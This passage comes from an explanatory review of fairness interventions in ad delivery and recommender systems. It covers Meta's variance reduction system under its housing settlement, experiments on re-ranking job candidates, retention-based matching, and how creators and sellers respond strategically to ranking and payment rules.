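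Still, the design of VRS makes the result plausible. Its bid reductions are more reliable than its increases, and its reward depends on how a batch of impressions divides between groups, not on how many people see the ad or what they cost to reach. An ad that loses cheap impressions in one group may have to spend its budget on more expensive ones in the other. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS changed their bids, so a landlord whose ad reached fewer people couldn't tell why.

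### Splitting the budget instead

A correction of this kind can cost less. Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each of the groups examined (Black, White, male and female users), at a lower cost per person.

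This is good evidence that Meta's version of VRS was not the cheapest way to reach a mixed audience, at least for small ads. It doesn't show that a split budget would satisfy the settlement. Equal budgets produce equal impressions only if both groups cost the same to reach. If 1,000 impressions cost $5 for men and $10 for women, a budget of $10 for each group buys 2,000 impressions for men and 1,000 for women. The delivery variance is 17% against a target of 50%. The platform would have to give more of the budget to the group more expensive to reach, and adjust the split as prices changed.

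Housing advertisers couldn't do this themselves, because the settlement prohibits targeting options that relate to protected characteristics. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta do it for them, since it already estimates race for VRS and offers tools that automatically divide an advertiser's budget. But to assign users to campaigns, Meta would need a gender and race label for every user at the moment of delivery. Each ad would also need eight campaigns, one for each combination of two genders and four racial categories. VRS is harder to understand and apparently more expensive, but it needs group data only to count impressions.

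### What the settlement's terms permit

Imana and colleagues also looked for ways a company could comply with the settlement's terms without giving more people access to housing ads. The ways they found are weaknesses in the metric, and the audit doesn't show that Meta exploited them.

The metric counts impressions instead of people. If an algorithm shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each group gets half the impressions. With a target of 50% for each group, the delivery variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who saw the ad, and comparing it across groups.

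Meta has to keep race variance within 10% for 81% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Every ad above that threshold counts equally toward the target, even if it has a million impressions. The other 19% could exceed the 10% limit, and the terms don't specify which ads these may be.

To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analyzed about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. They used political ads because Meta publishes spending and impression figures for them, and they assumed that housing and job ads vary similarly in size.

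| Ads left out | Impressions left out, if chosen at random | Impressions left out, if the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race variance of at most 10%) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (race variance of at most 5%) | 39% | 90.3% |

Meta could therefore meet the 81% target while leaving nearly four-fifths of impressions unadjusted. The compliance reviews provide a little evidence that it did not neglect larger ads. In mid-2024, race coverage at the 10% threshold was 85.5% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, compared with 83.8% for all ads with at least 300. If Meta had been concentrating on small ads, one would expect coverage to be lower for the larger ones. But the reviews group together all ads above about 1,000 impressions, so we can't tell from these figures how well the very largest campaigns were covered.

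Guidehouse could check this because Meta already gives it the impressions and variance for each ad. Imana and colleagues recommend that Guidehouse compare the sizes of ads that meet the threshold with those of ads that don't, and that future agreements set separate targets for small and large campaigns.

The terms also allow leveling down, because they don't stop total impressions from falling. The audit's hair product ads show this happening under VRS. A rule that VRS must not reduce an ad's total impressions would limit the problem, but a platform could make up the total by showing the ad repeatedly to the same people. The rule would therefore work better combined with a measure of reach.

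Another gap in VRS is that it measures gender and race separately. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black men and half to White women, the ad is balanced by gender and, with equal targets for Black and White users, by race, even though no Black women or White men see it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the audit, criticizes VRS for ignoring such combinations. The explainer also points out that VRS covers only gender and race, whereas the Justice Department's complaint had included religion, disability, family status and national origin.

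### The case for VRS, and the end of court oversight

Despite these gaps, VRS did what the settlement asked. Meta's test, the compliance reviews and the outside audit all indicate that it brought the audiences of housing ads closer to the target. Timmaraju and colleagues describe it as the first system deployed at this scale to pursue fairness in personalized advertising for more than one protected characteristic. They also emphasize that the controller doesn't receive anyone's gender or race, and that ads should remain reasonably relevant because the target still follows the advertiser's choice of audience.

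When Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the coverage targets in January 2023, the department stressed that Meta would be subject to court oversight and regular review. Kristen Clarke, then head of the department's Civil Rights Division, called the agreement "a pivotal step" in holding the company responsible for biased ad delivery. LinkedIn, by contrast, has never had to meet a published target for its candidate rankings, and outsiders had to audit them without its permission. Because Meta's targets were public and enforceable in court, critics could at least identify what they left out.

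That oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta had agreed to meet the targets and submit compliance reports only until then, and it is unclear whether Meta still applies VRS to housing ads, or how strictly. In December 2025, the Justice Department's page on the case listed only five reviews, the last for May to August 2024, although three more reporting periods had ended since. The department's separate page of updates had not changed since January 2025. Reviews may have continued without appearing on either page.

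Without relying on Meta or the government, outside researchers could repeat the paired-ad method to see whether the housing tag still changes who sees an ad. The method requires only an ordinary advertising account and a voter file.

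## Whether balanced exposure changes outcomes

A job candidate who moves up a ranking benefits only if an employer then hires them. LinkedIn's test of DetGreedy counted recruiters' messages but not how many went to women. In the audit of Meta's ads, reach often fell for both groups even as their shares came closer to the target. To find out whether exposure changes outcomes, researchers have to record what people do after they see the ranking.

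### An experiment with stand-in employers

For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju asked 1,079 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to act as employers. Each participant chose workers for three jobs: shopping, event staffing and help with moving house. For each job, they saw ten real TaskRabbit workers, seven men and three women, with their number of completed tasks, share of positive reviews and reliability rating, and picked four in order of preference. The researchers gave every worker a common White name to keep race from affecting the choices, and randomly paired three lists of workers with the three jobs.

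Participants saw the workers in TaskRabbit's own order, in random order or in an order re-ranked with DetGreedy. TaskRabbit's order put at most one woman in the top five, because the team had chosen lists like that. The target for re-ranking was 42% women, their share of all TaskRabbit workers.

The re-ranked lists put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. This gave the average woman slightly more exposure than the average man (0.473 against 0.447). With a 42% target and these scores, DetGreedy's published rule would have put the women third, fifth and eighth, so the experiment tested a somewhat stronger correction than the one LinkedIn described.

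The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women, who were 30% of the candidates.

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
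| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking affected participants' first choices much more than their four choices overall. For moving jobs, women's share of first choices rose by 17 percentage points, so about one participant in six would have hired a woman instead of a man if there had been only one opening. Women's share of all four choices rose by 5 points, or about one extra woman for every five participants. Many participants apparently would have picked a woman third or fourth anyway, and re-ranking moved her up their list. The benefit to women therefore depends on whether an employer hires the first choice or interviews all four.

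Random order produced about two-thirds of the re-ranked lists' gain in first choices for moving jobs and about half for the other two job types. Random order gives men and women equal exposure on average, and the re-ranked lists nearly did too. Much of the benefit therefore came from no longer ranking women low, as TaskRabbit's order did, and a simple shuffle could also achieve that when all the candidates are suitable.

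### Why the job and the records mattered

Sühr and colleagues also showed some participants the same lists with the genders swapped, so that three men had the three women's records and positions. In TaskRabbit's order, these three profiles received 10.3% of first choices for moving jobs when shown as women and 17.3% when shown as men. For shopping, they received 20.7% as women and 16.1% as men. The participants seem to have favored men for moving jobs, regardless of their records.

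A better position can partly make up for such a preference. After re-ranking, the three received about the same share of first choices for moving jobs when presented as women (27.7%) as when presented as men (25.8%). Across all four choices, they still received a slightly larger share as men (30.9%) than as women (28.5%).

The effect also varied with the workers' records. In one list, several men had completed hundreds of tasks, one of them 634, while the women had completed 141, 41 and 7. Re-ranking raised the women's share of first choices for moving jobs from 4.8% to 12.3%. In another list, where hardly anyone had experience, it raised their share from 1.6% to 8.5%.

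The remaining list included a woman with ten completed tasks, more than anyone else. TaskRabbit ranked her sixth, and re-ranking moved her to second. Women's share of first choices for moving jobs in this list rose from 24.6% to 60.7%. The list accounts for about 70% of the overall increase in first choices for movers, but each percentage is based on only about 60 participants. The most striking result of the experiment may therefore reflect one well-qualified woman whom TaskRabbit had ranked too low.

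For all four choices, the largest gain for movers was in the list where nobody had much experience, from 11.9% to 21.6%. Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking works best when the women's records resemble the men's, and has less effect when the men are far more experienced or when employers already choose women about as often as men. This conclusion is plausible but tentative, because the team's stricter test found no significant difference in the effect between jobs or lists, although the overall advantage of re-ranking over TaskRabbit's order was significant.

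Some participants already applied their own fairness rules. In about 12% of a sample of 100 longer comments, participants said they had tried to balance men and women. A few had favored one gender for one job and made up for it in another. People who intend to include a woman will do so wherever the ranking puts her, which may be another reason the totals for all four choices moved so little.

Nobody was hired, and participants earned 85 cents for about six minutes' work. All ten workers fit on one screen, so position probably mattered less than it does when a recruiter has to click through several pages. But the instructions said that the computer ranked workers partly by how likely they were to do the job well, which may have made participants trust the ranking more. The experiment is good evidence that position affects choices between similar candidates, but it doesn't show how many more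 women a real platform would place in jobs.

### Who gains within a group

A rule for group shares usually leaves each group in its own score order, so re-ranking helps some members of a group more than others. In the list of inexperienced workers, the women moved from eighth, ninth and tenth place to second, fourth and sixth. The highest-scoring woman's position weight doubled, from 0.315 to 0.631, while the second's rose by 43% and the third's by 23%.

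Some members of a group can even lose when the group gains. *Fairness for All* (Pellegrini, Faraco and Deldjoo, 2023) reproduced the provider side of CPFair, a re-ranking method, on five datasets with five recommenders for each. Li and Hong later criticized CPFair for moving exposure to a few providers in each group. *Fairness for All* groups items by popularity rather than demographics, with the most popular 20% in one group and the remaining 80% in the other.

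The method chooses each user's list to maximize

total predicted relevance − λ × distance from the target shares of the two groups

where λ sets how much the shares matter. Pellegrini and colleagues then measured how well known the recommended items were within each group. Their novelty score is higher when the recommendations include more obscure items. To protect these items, they also tried multiplying each item's relevance by its novelty, raised to a power that sets the strength of the adjustment. The table gives results for one recommender on a dataset of beauty products.

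| | Original lists | Re-ranked | Re-ranked, light novelty adjustment | Re-ranked, heavy novelty adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity between the groups | 46.2 | 22.6 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy | 0.0093 | 0.0087 | 0.0093 | 0.0055 |
| Average novelty within the groups | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Ordinary re-ranking halved the disparity between the groups but reduced novelty within them by about 60%. Novelty fell among unpopular items as well as popular ones, and similar losses appeared in nearly all the datasets.

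For example, suppose a shop ranks 1,000 products by popularity and treats the top 200 as the popular group. A re-ranker has to show the other 800 more often. The easiest way is to recommend product 201 repeatedly, since it is nearly as popular as product 200 and many users will accept it. The group of 800 reaches its target, but product 900 gains no exposure and may lose the few places it had in the lists of people with unusual tastes. Pellegrini and colleagues likewise suspect that the fixed line between the two groups causes the problem.

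The light adjustment reduced the disparity further and restored the lost accuracy, although novelty stayed well below its original level. The heavy adjustment raised novelty above the original but cut accuracy by about 40%. Novelty is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because it rises whenever an obscure product appears, whether or not anyone wants it. These tests used stored data, so they can't show who would have made a sale.

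The same thing could happen with demographic groups. If a music service promised female artists a larger share of its recommendations, it could keep the promise by recommending its few most famous women more often. Its report on group shares would look the same as if hundreds of lesser-known women had gained listeners.

### When the goal is to keep users

Platforms often care more about whether people stay than about exposure. Kishimoto and colleagues found that dating-site users with few matches were the most likely to leave. They call fairness "at best, a heuristic proxy for retention" and argue that a platform that wants to keep its users should optimize for retention directly.

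The MRet algorithm estimates how each user's chance of staying on the platform rises with their number of matches. It then recommends the people whose matches would raise these chances most, counting both the person who sees the recommendation and the person recommended.

Suppose a site can show a visitor either Ana or Ben. Ana has no matches, and one match would raise her chance of staying from 50% to 70%. Ben has five, and one more would raise his from 90% to 91%. The visitor has a 10% chance of matching with Ana and a 30% chance with Ben. Showing Ana therefore adds 2 percentage points to her chance of staying (0.10 × 20), while showing Ben adds 0.3 to his (0.30 × 1). If the visitor would benefit about equally either way, MRet shows Ana. A site that maximizes matches shows Ben, and a rule that makes exposure proportional to merit gives Ben three times as much exposure as Ana.

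Kishimoto and colleagues first tested MRet on 2,000 simulated users. It kept more of them than any alternative, though it produced only about 70% as many matches as an algorithm that maximized matches. That algorithm produced far more matches than random recommendations but kept barely more users. FairCo kept fewer users than MRet at every setting tried, even in a version that aimed for equal exposure instead of exposure in proportion to merit.

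FairCo and a version of MRet that knew the true retention curves produced similar numbers of matches, spread similarly across users, but gave them to different people. Some users in the simulation are content with few matches and others need many. MRet gave most users at least as many as they needed, while FairCo gave some too few and others more than enough. A rule based on exposure can't make this distinction because it has no information about what each person needs.

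A second simulation used data from a large Japanese dating platform, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Here the fairness rules did worse than maximizing matches. Most pairs had almost no chance of matching, so spreading exposure widely produced very few matches for anyone. MRet again kept the most users.

These results favor MRet partly because the simulations score each algorithm on the same kind of retention curve that MRet is designed to maximize. The curves may also overstate how much matches improve retention. People who use a dating site often tend to get more matches and to log in again the next month, even if the matches don't affect whether they stay. In that case, giving a match to someone who was about to leave might not keep them on the site.

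### A live test on a job site

Only a live trial can settle that question, and such trials are rare. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, report one from Wantedly Visit, a job-matching site where recruiters browse recommended candidates and write to those they like. The site had ranked candidates by the chance that a recruiter would write and the candidate would reply. For the trial, it raised the scores of candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages:

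new score = old score + β × γⁿ

Here β is the size of the boost and n is the number of times the candidate already appears near the top of recruiters' lists. With γ below 1, the boost shrinks as n grows, which keeps the same few people from receiving all the extra exposure. Candidates with a very low chance of a match received no boost.

The trial ran from November 10 to December 8, 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. In the treatment group, the odds that a candidate would stop using the site were 4.3% lower (p ≈ 0.13) and matches were 5.4% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The team found no sign that more companies left.

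The design made a real effect hard to detect. The site randomly assigned recruiters, not candidates, to groups, and the two groups of recruiters saw many of the same candidates. Each group had roughly 20,000 candidates, and about 14,000 were in both. Restricting the analysis to candidates who were in only one group gave a similar but even less certain estimate, with odds 5.2% lower. Ute and colleagues also didn't check whether the boosted candidates received more exposure, messages or matches. If the boost had no effect on retention, we can't tell whether it failed to get candidates noticed or getting noticed didn't make them more likely to stay.

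The site boosted candidates based on how little contact they had received, not on gender or race, so the trial is only indirect evidence about rules for group shares. Like LinkedIn's test, it still suggests that a platform can help neglected candidates without an obvious loss to employers.

### Simulated sales

For marketplaces, much of the evidence comes from simulations. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) used stored data to study the effects of guaranteeing every seller a minimum number of recommendations. Seputis works at Vinted, a marketplace for secondhand goods.

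Earlier research had found that guaranteeing sellers exposure could leave recommendations almost as relevant to buyers. Seputis and colleagues found that this holds when each buyer sees one item but not when each sees several. Suppose a site has 1,000 buyers and 100 sellers. If every buyer sees one item, exact equality requires each seller to appear 10 times, and most sellers have ten interested buyers. If every buyer sees ten items, each seller must appear 100 times, and a seller with specialized goods is much less likely to have that many interested buyers. On three datasets, full equality with ten items per buyer reduced the relevance of recommendations by 15% to 25%.

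More moderate guarantees sometimes raised the simulated value of sales by moving exposure away from sellers who already had plenty. But the simulation assumes that the chance of a sale is proportional to predicted relevance and that buyers pay equal attention to every item on the list, so a seller with more exposure sells more by assumption. Seputis and colleagues present their work as an offline tool for studying trade-offs, not a finished system for a live marketplace.

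A platform could choose a measure closer to what sellers want than exposure. *Strategic Coupon Allocation for Increasing Providers' Sales Experiences in Two-sided Marketplaces* (2024) proposes counting how many sellers make a sale. Total revenue would not show this, because it can rise while most sellers sell nothing. The paper uses the count to decide which coupons to issue, but a platform could also use it to evaluate a ranking.

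### How gaps can grow under equal exposure

A ranking can also affect later rankings. On a social network, someone who gains connections may then appear in more recommendations. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulates this process for a feature like "People you may know". Most of the team worked at LinkedIn, but the simulation doesn't use LinkedIn's data.

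The simulated network has 1,000 members, 65% in a majority group and 35% in a minority group. The average majority member starts with about 34 connections and the average minority member with about 26, a difference of 30%. Over 2,500 time steps, members visit the site, see 20 recommended people and connect with some of them. The model makes three main assumptions:

- Members with more connections visit more often.
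- They also accept more of the recommendations they see.
- Two people are more likely to connect if they are similar or have connections in common.

Akpinar and colleagues compared recommendations made without any fairness rule to recommendations that had to give both groups equal average exposure per person in every list. Without a rule, the majority group received 75.5% of the exposure, and its members ended up with 60% more connections than minority members. The equal-exposure rule reduced the majority's share of exposure to 66.3%, close to its share of the population, but the gap in connections still grew.

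Balanced exposure can still lead to unequal outcomes because exposure is only one of several steps in making a connection. Suppose a majority member sees 13 people from the majority and 7 from the minority, matching each group's share of the population. If they connect with 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, they gain 3.9 majority connections and 1.4 minority ones. The minority gets 35% of the exposure but only 26% of the new connections. Each connection also counts for the person who made it, which favors the majority because its members visit more often and accept more recommendations.

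The gap still grew under equal exposure, but more slowly than it did without the rule, and the average minority member ended up with about two more connections. The paper's results show only that parity rules fail to stop bias from amplifying over time, although Behzad and colleagues summarize it as showing that such rules can amplify bias.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried equalizing the expected number of connections that recommended people gain from each list. This slowed the growth further but didn't stop it, because the rule covers only the people who appear in lists, not those who view them. When both are counted, the majority gained 68.7% of new connections.

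A simpler mathematical model helps to separate these causes. In it, new members join one at a time, each makes exactly one connection, and nobody returns, so differences in how often people visit play no part. Suppose 35% of newcomers belong to the minority, and people accept 70% of recommendations from their own group and 30% from the other. Under equal exposure, 35% of recommendations are of minority members. The chance that a newcomer connects with a minority member is then

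for a minority newcomer: (0.35 × 0.7) ÷ (0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.3) = 56%

for a majority newcomer: (0.35 × 0.3) ÷ (0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.7) = 19%

Since 65% of newcomers belong to the majority, only about 32% of all newcomers connect with a minority member. In the long run, the average minority member has about 7% fewer connections than the average majority member, compared with about 12% fewer without the exposure rule. The difference settles at the same level even if the two groups start out equal, because it comes from people's preference for their own group.

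Akpinar and colleagues prove that a different rule closes the gap in this model. The rule keeps adjusting the recommendations so that 35% of newcomers connect with a minority member, rather than fixing how often minority members appear. This requires the platform to monitor those connections. The proof no longer holds if one group visits more often or accepts more recommendations than the other.

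The team chose the simulation's assumptions and the strength of each effect themselves. They point out that people with large networks might stop looking at recommendations and wait for invitations, which would weaken the effect. The simulation shows that a gap can keep growing under equal exposure, but it doesn't show how fast gaps grow on any real network.

### Evidence that gaps can shrink

Feedback can also help a disadvantaged group. In a 2021 simulation of music recommendation by Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, which Akpinar and colleagues describe, repeatedly re-ranking songs to reduce the gender imbalance made the underlying recommender itself fairer. If people play the songs they see in a re-ranked list, the next model learns from those plays. This result also comes from a simulation, and it concerns what the software recommends, not what musicians earn.

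Cao, Helic and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time*, studied three real networks with more men than women: emails between employees of the energy company Enron, shared board memberships in Norway, and joint papers in computer science. For successive periods, they trained six recommenders on each network as it stood and measured the gap between men's and women's shares of the recommendations. The gap shrank over time for every recommender in all three networks.

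But the gap also depends on how many women are in the network. If women go from 20% to 30% of both the members and the recommendations, the gap between men's and women's shares of the recommendations falls from 60 to 40 percentage points, even though the average woman appears no more often relative to the average man. Women's share of the members rose in all three networks. When Cao and colleagues adjusted for group size, they found no improvement in the email and board networks and a slight worsening among computer scientists.

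Cao and colleagues also built artificial networks with equal numbers of men and women. When nearly all connections were between people of the same gender, the recommenders mostly suggested men to men and women to women. Men and women each made up half of the recommendations overall, but few people saw anyone of the other gender. The study's main measure compares the shares of men and women within each person's list, so the measured disparity was large.

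Their findings don't contradict the simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, because nobody in these networks saw the recommendations. The networks changed for other reasons, such as more women joining company boards. To test whether equal exposure leaves a growing gap, a platform would have to apply the rule for months or years and compare each group's new connections with those formed in a similar network that didn't use the rule.

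## How creators and sellers respond to ranking rules

Providers learn what a ranking rewards and change what they make. Most of the tests described so far don't capture this, because they keep the items fixed and change only their order. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) notes that musicians have altered the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed led to more negative political messaging in Poland.

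Researchers model providers' responses to ranking rules as a game. Each provider chooses what to make, and the ranking rule then determines how much exposure each gets. The game is in equilibrium when no provider could do better by changing only their own choice.

### A small exposure game

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example with two providers and three users. Provider A can make a quiz or a tutorial (labels added here), and provider B has only one item. The table shows how much each user would like each item.

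| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's quiz | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's tutorial | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The platform shows each user the item they would like most. If A makes the tutorial, A reaches only user 3, and the users' total satisfaction is 2.6. If A makes the quiz, users 2 and 3 slightly prefer it to B's item, so A reaches both, and total satisfaction is 2.0. A wants exposure and therefore makes the quiz, which lowers total satisfaction even though the platform ranks perfectly at every step.

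Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no rule can always show an item, guarantee an equilibrium in which providers don't need to randomize, and meet a short list of fairness conditions. One condition is that items a user likes equally have the same chance of appearing. Their solution sometimes shows nothing. For example, if two providers' items score 0.9 and 0.8 for how much a user likes them, the providers split 0.8 equally, and the provider with the higher score also gets the remaining 0.1. The items then appear with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and nothing is shown 10% of the time.

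Under this rule, A can expect 1.6 views with the tutorial and 0.7 with the quiz, so A makes the tutorial. Even if an empty space is worth nothing to users, their total satisfaction is 2.1, slightly more than when the platform always showed the best match. The rule suits advertising better than a feed, because a page still works without the ad.

### How randomness and costs affect variety

In the exposure game studied by Hron and colleagues, the platform adds some randomness:

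chance of seeing an item = e^(item's match ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(each item's match ÷ τ)

A larger τ makes the choice more random. Suppose ten creators serve two equally large audiences with different tastes. A general item matches both audiences at 0.71, while a specialized item matches one audience at 1 and the other at 0. If all ten creators make general items, each gets 10% of the exposure. A creator who switches to a specialized item would get 34% with τ at 0.1 but only 9% with τ at 1. Hron and colleagues prove that when τ is high enough, no creator can gain more than a negligible amount by moving away from the audience's average taste.

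Stochastic ranking, which several equal-exposure methods use, could make it less worthwhile to produce anything specialized if it shows users many items that don't suit them. Shuffling items that suit a user about equally well should do little harm. This is an inference from the model, and none of the studies described here tested it on a platform.

Creators' responses can also change disparities between groups. Hron and colleagues simulated the game with film preferences from a dataset in which 71% of users were men. Models that represented tastes in more detail gave creators more reason to aim at men. With music data, such models favored content resembling that of male artists. The simulations assume that creators know the whole system and can make anything they like.

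Production costs also affect whether creators specialize. In a model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, creators choose a genre and a level of quality, and cost rises as quality to the power β. In the simplest case, two users want entirely different things. An item that satisfies one of them costs 1, and an item that satisfies both just as well costs 2 when β is 2, but 4 when β is 4. However many creators there are, they all make the same genre if β is at most 2 and specialize if it is higher. Without specialization, competition reduces their profits to zero.

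### Quality and clickbait in one model

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, ask when a reward for engagement produces better content and when it produces clickbait. Each creator chooses a level of quality, q, and a level of gaming, g, such as a sensational headline. In one version of the model:

engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γ × g

user's benefit = q − g ÷ t + α

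Gaming is cheaper than quality, so γ is less than 1. The user's tolerance for gaming is t, and α is the benefit of content made with no effort at all. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those that leave the user no worse off than if they had skipped it. Being shown is worth 1, so

creator's payoff = chance of being shown − cost

Suppose there are two creators, with γ = 0.1, t = 1 and α = 0.5. An extra unit of engagement costs 0.1 through gaming and 1 through quality, so creators begin with gaming. Once gaming, g, reaches 0.5, the user's benefit is zero. Beyond that point, a creator must match any further gaming with an equal increase in quality to keep the user, so the total cost is 1.1g − 0.5.

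No single choice can be an equilibrium, because a rival who knew it could win by doing slightly more. Creators therefore vary their choices at random, with

chance that a creator's gaming is at most g = cost of making content with gaming g

until the cost reaches 1. A creator who spends 0.6 then beats the rival 60% of the time, for an expected payoff of zero. Every other amount between 0 and 1 gives the same payoff, and spending more than 1 loses money, so neither creator has a reason to change. With P creators, the chance equals the cost raised to the power 1/(P − 1).

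The table shows the average values for the item the user sees in this equilibrium and in the equilibria for two other ranking rules.

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 0.00 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ranking by engagement leads creators to produce both better content and more clickbait than recommending at random does. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are alike and get some value from content made without effort, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendation, because creators add clickbait until it cancels almost all the content's benefit. If users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, engagement ranking can be better or worse for them than random recommendation.

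Creators add quality only because users would otherwise leave. If they can hold users' attention with gaming alone, as they can here up to g = 0.5, they produce only clickbait. The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. If users have to click to find out that a headline is misleading, creators would presumably have less reason to add quality.

In this model, quality falls as gaming takes more effort. In the example, average quality is 0.67 when gaming takes no effort, 0.56 when γ is 0.1 and 0.28 when γ is 0.5. Creators still need gaming to compete, and the effort they put into it can't go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their metrics, because creators would no longer have to work them out. But the higher quality doesn't help users here, because it comes with more gaming. Their benefit is zero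 when gaming takes no effort and 0.01 when γ is 0.5.

Engagement ranking can even reduce engagement. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases where a platform would get more engagement by ranking for quality, if it could measure quality. In these cases, users' tolerances differ widely, so each creator aims at one type of user, can win only a small audience and invests little.

They tested one prediction, that gaming and quality rise together, on data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They used readers' ratings of a tweet's anger to represent gaming, and its number of likes to represent quality. Angrier tweets did have more likes, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was close to zero. This is weak support for the model, and since likes are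 themselves a form of engagement, and people may like a tweet because it is angry, it doesn't show that angrier tweets are of higher quality.

### Splitting accounts

Fairness rules create incentives of their own. The default target in the method by Li and Hong gives every provider an equal share of exposure. Suppose 100 providers each get 1%, and one of them opens more accounts until it has 25. There are now 124 accounts, so that provider gets 25/124, or 20%, and everyone else drops to 0.8%. In general, a provider with k accounts among n − 1 honest competitors gets

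share = k ÷ (n − 1 + k)

A measure of inequality between accounts would still be perfect.

A fixed share for each group doesn't prevent a creator from gaining exposure by splitting into several accounts. Suppose ten female musicians have one account each, and a service divides 30% of its exposure equally among their accounts. If one of them splits her account into 25, the group still gets 30%, but her share of all exposure rises from 3% to 22%, and the other nine together drop from 27% to 8%.

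If a rule allocates exposure by an average, such as a star rating, a provider can gain exposure by splitting an account, because each new account gets as much exposure as the original. Allocating exposure according to a total, such as each provider's sales, is safer because splitting an account doesn't increase the total.

Providers can also exploit platforms that test new items by uploading copies. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) studies this problem in UCB1, a standard method that favors items with little data. UCB1 treats each copy as a new item and gives it fresh trials, so providers gain by making unlimited copies. The paper's alternative chooses a provider before choosing one of that provider's items, and limits the trials per provider. This removes the gain from copying items, but providers can still gain by opening new accounts.

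These results come from arithmetic and models. *Fair ranking* likewise describes duplication as something fairness rules may encourage, not as something providers have done in response to a deployed rule. X's published settings could create the same incentive, since they penalize repeat appearances by one author and boost some posts by authors with few followers. Someone who spread their posts over ten small accounts could avoid the penalty and qualify for the boost.

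### False group claims

A rule that reserves places for a group gives outsiders a reason to claim membership. Suppose a search finds 80 men and 20 women, the men score higher, and DetGreedy fills 25 places. It selects 20 men and five women. Now the five men who just missed the list register as women. The software counts 25 women in the pool, raises their target to 25% and selects six people registered as women, but five are those men and only one is actually a woman. The platform's records still show that it met the target.

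This is also an inference. The effect on the list would be the same as with the labeling errors described earlier, except that these errors favor the people who cause them. How easily someone could do this depends on where the labels come from. LinkedIn infers gender from first names, so a candidate would have to apply under a different name, which most people would not do for a small gain in rank. It would be easier if candidates chose their own label on a form.

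People can also withhold information. *Fair ranking* gives the example of colleges that make test scores optional to be fair to applicants who couldn't take the test. Applicants who took it and did badly can then hide their scores.

### Mass uploads of AI-generated music

Mass uploading is well documented. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement from October, reports that the music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. In June 2025 the figure was just over 20,000, or 18% of uploads, according to *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System* (Jaime.Deezer, 2025).

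AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Their share is low partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. It had excluded more than 42 million of them by August 2026. If Deezer gave every new track equal exposure, AI-generated music would get more than half of that exposure on peak days. These figures all come from Deezer, which also sells its detection software to other companies.

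The observed fraud exploits payment rules, not fairness rules. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of the musician Michael Smith. US authorities charged him in September 2024, alleging that he used over a thousand bot accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected more than $10 million in royalties.

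Using bots to stream one's own songs can be profitable because many services pool subscription revenue and divide it in proportion to streams. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay $10 a month and play 300 songs, and the service passes on 70% of the money. An artist then adds a $10 bot account that plays the artist's own songs 10,000 times. Those plays make up 3.2% of all streams and earn the artist about $226. If the service instead divided each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played, the artist would get back $7 of the $10 subscription, a loss of $3.

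Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues prove that this second rule makes it unprofitable to add fake users or pay real ones to change what they play, and that artists gain nothing by splitting into several identities. But under this rule, a stream from someone who listens less is worth more. They propose a modified version that keeps these protections and makes payments per stream more equal.

### Defenses and their costs

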